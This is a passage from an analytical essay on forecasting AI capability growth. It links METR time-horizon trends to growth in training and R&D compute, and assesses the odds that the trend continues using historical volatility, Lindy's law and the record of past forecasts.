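
horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

Horizon growth equals compute growth times a constant multiplier, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, which means that doubling training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by 1.37. In OpenAI's data for 2018–2025, total R&D compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the whole multiplier was about 1.

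The historical data can't show that compute caused the growth in horizons, because any two exponentially growing series have a constant ratio of growth rates, even if they are unrelated. The causal claim depends on the model, especially the second step.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If the power law is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores.

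A fit with one slope for all 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark had an R² of 0.906. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest Llama model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training error, and R² rose to 0.949.

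The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. It also tests only the first step of the derivation, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more doubtful assumption.

### How a slowdown delays milestones

Suppose the horizon is now 5.2 hours and doubles every seven months. A one-month horizon (167 hours) is then five doublings away. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it needs seven doublings to reach one month. Halving compute growth turns the seven-month doubling time into 14 months.

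| One-month horizon | Doublings needed | No slowdown | Compute growth halves now | Compute growth halves after 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% reliability | 5 | 35 months | 70 months | 49 months |
| At 80% reliability | 7 | 49 months | 98 months | 77 months |

Each doubling after the slowdown starts takes seven months longer, so harder milestones are delayed more. In the last column, the delay is 14 months at 50% reliability and 28 months at 80%.

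Whitfill and colleagues based their own projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

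The four-year delay depends on starting from a slow trend. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the rate METR estimates from data since 2023, a one-month horizon would arrive in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then not delay that milestone, though it could still delay longer horizons.

### How long compute can keep growing

OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If chip performance per dollar improves by its usual 49%, the money will buy about 4.5 times as much computing as in 2025. But larger spending plans don't necessarily remove the slowdown. The horizon's growth depends on how fast compute grows, not on its level, so a company that triples its spending this year must triple it again next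 year to keep up the pace.

The largest developers can increase their computing power faster than the rest of the world for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so large a share that their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. If their growth slowed from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate for newly sold computing power, a seven-month doubling time would become about 12 months. Epoch AI also sees signs that chip growth has slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

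Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth also has a limit. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, if they can get the electricity.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the data centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Grok 4, a mid-2025 model from xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from there, it would pass the upper figure around mid-2029. Developers could exceed that limit by spreading a run across several sites.

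*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal LessWrong projection, estimates that the largest model in 2031 will use only 11 times the pretraining compute of the largest model in 2028. That is 2.2-fold growth per year, almost exactly half the current rate on a log scale, so it corresponds to the 14-month doubling time in the example.

### Gains that training compute doesn't explain

The conversion rule also holds only if γ stays constant. The slight flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models suggests γ may fall. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for a falling γ, the fit improved to an R² of 0.972 and the delays grew, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

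Since 2024, however, capability has grown faster than the rule predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With a multiplier of about 1, horizons should also have grown about fourfold a year. METR's January 2026 figures show growth of 6.9-fold a year in data since 2023 and 17-fold a year in data since 2024. The gap is probably even wider, because OpenAI used a larger share of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, leaving about half for R&D.

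The ECI shows a similar change. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If training compute grew fivefold a year for both, each tenfold increase in compute corresponded to about 20 points at the faster rate and 9 at the slower one.

Individual models also fit the relationship poorly. GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to OpenAI's use of post-training, the additional training that can, for example, turn a basic language model into a reasoning model. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up post-training and was under pressure to release. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models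 gone?* reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

Total R&D compute is a better input series than the size of one training run. OpenAI's R&D spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its new flagship took less training. Only about 10% of the 2024 total went to the final training of released models, according to Epoch AI, and most of the rest went to experiments and other research.

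Total R&D compute still doesn't explain why horizons grew so much faster than before. Reasoning may have been a one-off improvement whose effect will fade, and the old relationship will then return. Or each unit of compute may now produce more progress than it used to, in which case the rule would predict growth that is too slow, with or without a slowdown. A few years of data can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason they can't distinguish a step from a steeper slope.

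### When AI does the research

The rule assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software at an increasing rate without more hardware.

They also tried a version that includes human researchers, in which labour has a weight of 0.67 in algorithmic research and experimental compute has a weight of 0.33. In this version, if compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Douglas and Verstyuk give labour a higher weight, 0.80, based on the share of value added that American R&D organisations spend on pay. That is probably too high for AI companies, which spend far more on chips than most research organisations do.

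Adding human staff makes little difference because their number grows slowly, but AI agents could multiply much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The table applies the growth rate for agents to Whitfill and colleagues' formula, assuming that agents make up almost the whole research workforce and are as useful as people. The first row sets the doubling time at seven months, and the other rows are calculated from it.

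| R&D compute growth per year | Research labour growth per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.6-fold | 7 months |
| 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 12.5 months |
| 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 8.3 months |
| 5-fold | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

In the formula, halving compute growth would barely slow the trend if there were enough AI labour, because extra researchers can substitute for experiments without limit. But if each idea needs a large experiment to test it, additional agents would mostly wait for chips. Agents also run on the same chips that experiments need, so their number depends on compute.

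There is good evidence that AI companies use agents heavily. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and Epoch AI found that researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

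These figures measure effort, though, and an agent-workday spent on a failed attempt counts as much as one spent on a successful attempt. Anthropic's benchmark index is closer to a measure of results. METR found that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but better agents are only one possible cause of the faster rise.

On the other side, Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that models of runaway progress usually ignore how hard it is to divide research among many workers (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Standard models assume that doubling the number of virtual researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If researchers have to wait for each other's results and then combine them, he argues, the benefit of each doubling shrinks, which could delay or prevent a runaway feedback loop.

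*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, shows how much feedback could change the forecast. In its model, the rate of progress equals research productivity times the square root of research compute. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Productivity rises tenfold as AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in every field. The first half of that advance takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

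Without the rise in productivity, the same equations give about 30 months for the full progression instead of 18. With the rise, halving compute growth from the start lengthens it only to about 22 months. These numbers follow from the paper's chosen settings, so they aren't evidence that feedback will be this strong. But they show that compute growth becomes a much weaker guide to the pace of progress if AI systems take over the research.

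### How visible training compute is

Developers of closed models now publish very little about their training. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its database still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the flagship models of 2026 probably used more compute. For GPT-6 Astra, the only public figure is a chip count. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the model's training run the company's first on more than 100,000 graphics processors.

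Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves, typically 30–50%. A run might last two to nine months, and using less precise arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed. If only the number of chips is known, the estimate can therefore vary about 15-fold, equal to 1.7 years of growth at the usual rate.

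In the LessWrong discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, a commenter offered an informal estimate of about 10²⁷ operations each for two other closed models, Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The calculation assumes 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives roughly the same figure, but none of the commenter's inputs comes from a disclosure about either model, and other commenters disputed the assumed model sizes.

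Epoch AI labels its least certain estimates of training compute "speculative", which means that the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. Its figure for GPT-4 is in this category. When Epoch has almost no information about a model's training, it may infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It warns researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute affects performance, because the argument would be circular. A model that scored well because of better algorithms would appear to have used more compute, and the data would seem to confirm that compute improves performance.

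This makes sudden gains hard to interpret. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether the model's large improvement came from an unusually large training run. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. The author could not find reliable compute figures for recent models and left the question open.

Total computing power is easier to observe, because large data centres are visible from satellites and companies report chip sales. OpenAI has also disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the last figure is equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.2 million. For Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's chips, the interval is wider, from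 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Those ranges are far narrower than the 15-fold range for a single run. But they cover total computing power, including what is used to serve customers, so a forecaster has to estimate the R&D share separately. If that share changes from year to year, R&D computing power will grow at a different rate from the total.

### Compute-based and capability-based forecasts

The best-known compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons with biology such as how much computation a human brain performs. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, with a median date of around 2050.

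The report stated every assumption explicitly, so readers could later check each one against the data. One assumption was that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. With a halving time of two and a half years, the compute needed falls fourfold in five years, compared with 243-fold at the threefold yearly rate that is now the usual estimate. A compute forecast can therefore get hardware growth roughly right and still be decades off because of the conversion from compute to capability. Cotra's 2026 forecast of the time horizon avoided this conversion but was still too low.

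The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also starts from time horizons, but its December 2025 model connects them to effective training compute. In a discussion with the blogger titotal, one reader called the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes "crucial". The table below shows why, assuming steady growth in effective compute and a first doubling that takes seven months.

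| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 29 months | 46 months |
| The same as the one before | 35 months | 70 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 43 months | 112 months |

The middle row is Whitfill and colleagues' power law, and the last row behaves like their version with a falling γ. In the first row, the doubling times never total more than 70 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at 70 months. After five doublings, the first and last rows are only 14 months apart, which would be hard to detect given METR's measurement errors. After ten, they are more than five years apart.

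According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compute-centric models now put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. The report also notes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how reliable its methods are. Track records therefore can't yet show whether compute-based or capability-based forecasts do better. The report recommends that independent researchers test the assumptions of influential models.

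### Which series to extend

The capability trend is usually the better choice for forecasts of up to about two years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so companies have already started building most of the large sites that will matter in that period. A sharp change in compute growth is therefore less likely than an error in converting compute into capability, and extending the capability trend avoids that conversion.

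For forecasts more than two years ahead, a forecaster should use both capability and compute trends. Whitfill and colleagues' rule combines them by multiplying the horizon's past growth rate by the ratio of future to past compute growth. The forecaster can extend the capability trend unchanged until compute growth is expected to slow, then apply the rule. If the ratio is one half, the new doubling time might reasonably range from about eight months, if AI labour is plentiful, to 14 months, if there is none. A falling γ would lengthen the doubling time further.

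The capability trend already includes the effect of past growth in compute. Raising the forecast because companies are building larger data centres counts the same growth twice, unless the new data centres add compute faster than the past trend. A forecaster who extrapolates the horizon at its historical rate is in effect predicting that compute will keep growing about fivefold a year, or that something else will compensate if it slows.

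A compute model is more useful than a capability trend when a specific event, such as an export ban or a fall in investment, would change the supply of chips or money. A capability trend cannot reflect such an event until it affects the scores. Compute is also the natural series to use for questions about compute itself, such as how many models will exceed a legal threshold based on the number of operations used in training.

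Neither trend can be trusted for long if AI systems start to do most of the research. The capability trend would then probably underestimate progress, and compute growth would explain less of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how much AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and recommends that companies measure it in a standard way. The most informative measurement would compare how quickly similar research projects finish with and without agents, using the same amount of compute.

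## Putting odds on the trend continuing

After choosing a measure and a curve, a forecaster still has to estimate how likely the trend is to continue. That probability depends on what counts as continuing, because growth in time horizons could slow down, speed up or stop, each with a different probability. Two simple methods estimate the odds without a theory of AI progress. One uses the forecast errors of past technologies, and the other uses only the age of the trend.

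### A forecast with borrowed volatility

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% time horizon doubles every 196.5 days over the full series since 2019. That is 1.86 doublings a year, and multiplying by 0.693 gives a drift of 1.29 a year in natural logarithms. The series is too short for a reliable estimate of its volatility, but a forecaster can borrow one from the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across 53 technologies:

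K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.29 = 1.00

The typical error after τ years is then K × √(τ + τ²/m), where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, here six. The full formula also multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), but that correction applies only when the volatility is estimated from the same few changes as the drift.

The central forecast after one year is 3.6-fold growth (e^1.29), with a typical error of 1.08 in natural-log units. Dividing and multiplying 3.6 by e^1.08 gives a range from 1.2-fold to 11-fold, which should contain about two outcomes in three. The table repeats the calculation for two years and for two variants. The last column gives the chance that, after two years, the horizon will be within a factor of two of the trend line, or at most 6.5 months ahead of or behind schedule.

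| Volatility | Growth after one year | Growth after two years | Chance of staying within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.6-fold (1.2 to 11) | 13-fold (2.6 to 67) | 33% |
| 1.00, with autocorrelation (θ = 0.63) | 3.6-fold (1.2 to 11) | 13-fold (1.9 to 92) | 28% |
| 0.61 | 3.6-fold (1.9 to 7.0) | 13-fold (4.9 to 35) | 51% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. With a volatility of 1.00, the forecast is 19 hours for November 2026 (range 6.6 to 57) and 70 hours for November 2027 (range 14 to 360). The same distribution gives the odds of reaching any threshold. For example, a one-month horizon (167 hours) is about half a typical error above the November 2027 forecast, so the chance of reaching it by then is about 30%.

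The borrowed volatility is the weak point, because the line it comes from has no data for technologies improving this fast. The horizon has grown at 1.29 a year, about one and a half times the rate of DNA sequencing, which was the fastest-improving technology in the sample at 0.84 a year. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a line to the logarithms of drift and volatility, which gives the 0.61 in the last row. The two lines give nearly the same volatility for solar panels but not for AI.

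The two lines diverge further when progress is faster. METR's doubling time of 88.6 days since 2024 corresponds to a drift of 2.86, at which the lines give volatilities of 2.2 and 1.1. If the drift were estimated from six yearly changes, the higher volatility would make even a one-year forecast uncertain by a factor of about 11 in each direction, which is too wide to be useful. If it were estimated from only the two changes since 2024, the factor would be about 15.

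One later measurement allows a rough check. By April 2026, the central forecast had risen to 8.6 hours, with a range of 4.6 to 16. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at or above the top of that range. A single result like that is unsurprising, and it changed the long-run rate very little. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists METR's fitted doubling times for data up to April as about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023, down from 196 and 131 in January.

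### The volatility of METR's own series

Estimating volatility from only the recent years of METR's data gives a very different result. The table shows the best model at the end of each year, with the rounded horizons from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| End of year | Best model | 50% horizon | Change in natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | – |
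| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 2.08 |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 2.30 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours | 2.20 |

The changes average 2.19, or ninefold growth a year, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. Taken at face value, these figures would imply that growth in 2026 will be between about eightfold and tenfold, and that a large departure from the trend is almost impossible.

Three yearly changes are too few to support that much confidence. A 95% interval for the volatility runs from 0.06 to 0.70, and Farmer and Lafond's full formula can't be used because it divides by m − 3, where m is the number of changes. The changes also vary less than measurement error alone would suggest. METR's interval for GPT-5, from 117 to 480 minutes, implies a typical measurement error of 0.36. If each model's error were independent, yearly changes would vary by about 0.5 even if progress were perfectly smooth.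 The models probably share much of their error, which cancels out when they are compared, and luck may account for the rest of the gap.

The slow years before 2022 matter more. If 1.29 is the average of the six yearly changes up to 2025, the first three averaged about 0.4. The volatility across all six is then about 1.0, the same as the borrowed figure. A forecaster who treats the slow years as random departures from one constant drift should expect departures of that size again. A forecaster who thinks growth moved permanently to a faster rate can use a smaller volatility, but must allow separately for the rate changing again.

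Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. The rise from 4 to 40 minutes in 2024 was mostly within that range, while the rise from 40 minutes to 6 hours in 2025 was entirely above it. The second rise may therefore have required much more progress, but the random walk treats the two as almost equal because it assumes that a given change in the logarithm means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

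### The age of the trend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggests that anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this Lindy's law and illustrates it with geysers. A visitor who learns that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption soon is quite likely.

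To derive the probability, suppose a trend will last L years in total and someone looks at it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t more years if L is less than T + t, which is the same as T/L being greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is:

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

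Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when t equals T, so the median remaining life is seven years. The average is infinite under this formula because extremely long trends remain too likely, although Alexander describes seven years as the average. The 95% interval for remaining life runs from about two months to 273 years.

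The most obvious objection is that the starting date is arbitrary. Two other dates are at least as easy to defend.

| Trend | Start | Approximate age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress, by Alexander's date | 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons | 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, measured by METR | October 2025 | 1 year | 67% |

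A defender can reply that these are different trends. If time horizons returned to doubling every 196 days, the faster growth that began in 2024 would end, but the exponential growth that began in 2019 would not. The 2024 trend could also end because growth speeds up again. A forecaster should therefore decide what would count as an ending before choosing the date. Treating the trends as separate removes the contradiction between 22% and 50%, but whether a new trend began in 2024 is still a judgement.

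Another objection is that people don't notice trends at random moments, but usually only after the growth has become striking. If people noticed trends only in the second half of the trends' lives, the chance that this one ends within two years would double to 44%. If they noticed trends only in the first half, a seven-year-old trend would have at least seven more years to run, so the chance would be zero. It isn't clear which bias applies to AI, because it attracts attention both for its past growth and for what people expect it to do next.

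Historical records avoid this problem if they include trends at every age. AI Impacts recorded 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, or about 460 years in total. It also counted 18 plateaus. If each plateau ended one of those periods, progress stopped at a rate of about 4% a year, or 8% over two years. This is well below 22%, although AI Impacts probably missed many short periods.

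The more serious objection is that forecasters do know something about the causes. In 2020, the trend in chess ratings was about 60 years old, so under Lindy's law it had a 6% chance of ending within four years. The top rating then almost stopped rising, and anyone who knew that the best programs were drawing nearly all their games had a reason to expect this.

Alexander accepts the general point and offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance. AI is only partly such a case. Analysts can estimate how fast companies will build data centres, but nobody knows why models improve so regularly as they get larger, or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. Alexander challenges people who confidently predict a halt without either a model of the causes or a reason to depart from the default.

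We can adjust the 22% using what is known about the trend's causes. According to Infobae, METR's study of Anthropic found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Suppose METR would be twice as likely to report this if the trend were going to last two more years than if it were going to end sooner. The odds of it ending then fall from 2:7 to 1:7, a probability of 12.5%. The factor of two is invented, and it shouldn't be much larger, because METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion.

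The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, however, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, companies can't expand it much faster than the budgets grow. METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress in 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

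### Predicted slowdowns and missed ones

Alexander's list of premature slowdown forecasts includes solar power outlooks that year after year showed new installations levelling off. He attributes them to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. United Nations demographers expected birth rates to level off in countries including South Korea, Colombia and Chile. South Korea's may finally have done so in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

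A long run of wrong slowdown forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a trend has a 5% chance of ending each year. A forecaster who predicts the end every year will be wrong 19 times, on average, before being right, while one who always predicts growth will be right those 19 times and then miss the most important change. Counting errors makes the second forecaster look far better, but neither has recognised that the risk was 5% each year. The solar outlooks also all came from one organisation, so they aren't many independent failures.

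People have also expected progress that did not come. Farmer and Lafond note that experts' forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Deep Thought's designers were too optimistic about deeper search, and extrapolating the airspeed record from the 1960s would have greatly overestimated later speeds. Alexander argues that an engineer could have calculated the limit of the engines then in use, and that an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next kind. Anyone forecasting a slowdown needs a specific argument like this, though it may be easier to make in hindsight.

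Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which count every forecast, showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. They are better evidence than collections of famous mistakes, because such collections can't show which kind of error is more common. There is therefore no general reason to shift a two-year forecast towards a slowdown or a speed-up.

### How recent AI forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI progress over the past two years have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching eight-hour time horizons by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. METR's estimates passed eight hours with Claude Opus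 4.6, six months after GPT-5's release.

In 2026, forecasts were more often too low. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 led Cotra to conclude within weeks that a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year was too low. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

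These are forecasts by a few people who follow AI closely. Larger panels offer a broader record, though most of their questions about AI have not yet resolved. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did equally well overall, so expertise apparently gave no advantage, at least over three years.

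Forecasters' accuracy over three years may not predict their accuracy over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn how the two are related once the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert still gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

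*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Nobody can score those forecasts yet. But well-calibrated forecasters have no reason to expect their next revision to be earlier rather than later, so repeated moves towards earlier dates would suggest that the first forecasts were too late.

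Whether the trend continues also depends on which tasks are counted. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the overestimate is growing. OpenAI's internal data provide a partial check on this claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

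Fitting METR's type of curve to the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, compared with every 6.5 months in METR's long-run trend and every 4.3 months in its trend since 2023. Even the October horizon is far below the 16 hours or more that METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These results support Naam on the level and on high reliability, but not on growth in the 50% horizon. The estimates are rough because they use only two bands, the 80% figures lie far outside both, and researchers may have given their agents different kinds of tasks in October than in March.

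METR's November 2026 update showed a similar divide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks that software can check but that models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A high probability that METR's main trend will continue should therefore not be applied to work that requires judgement.

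Disagreement among forecasters gives another way to set the width of a range. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts and half from disagreement between experts. If forecasts of time horizons behave similarly, one person's range is too narrow by a factor of about √2. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, 15 and 40 hours, imply a typical error of 0.58 in natural log units. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.82, and a range of one typical error either side of the 24-hour median then runs from about 11 to 55 hours.

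The forecast that borrowed its volatility from the prices of chemicals, milk and transistors gave a range of 6.6 to 57 hours for almost the same date. Its upper end is close to that of the other forecast, even though that one relies on a forecaster's judgement. But both start from METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, so an error in that estimate would shift them together.
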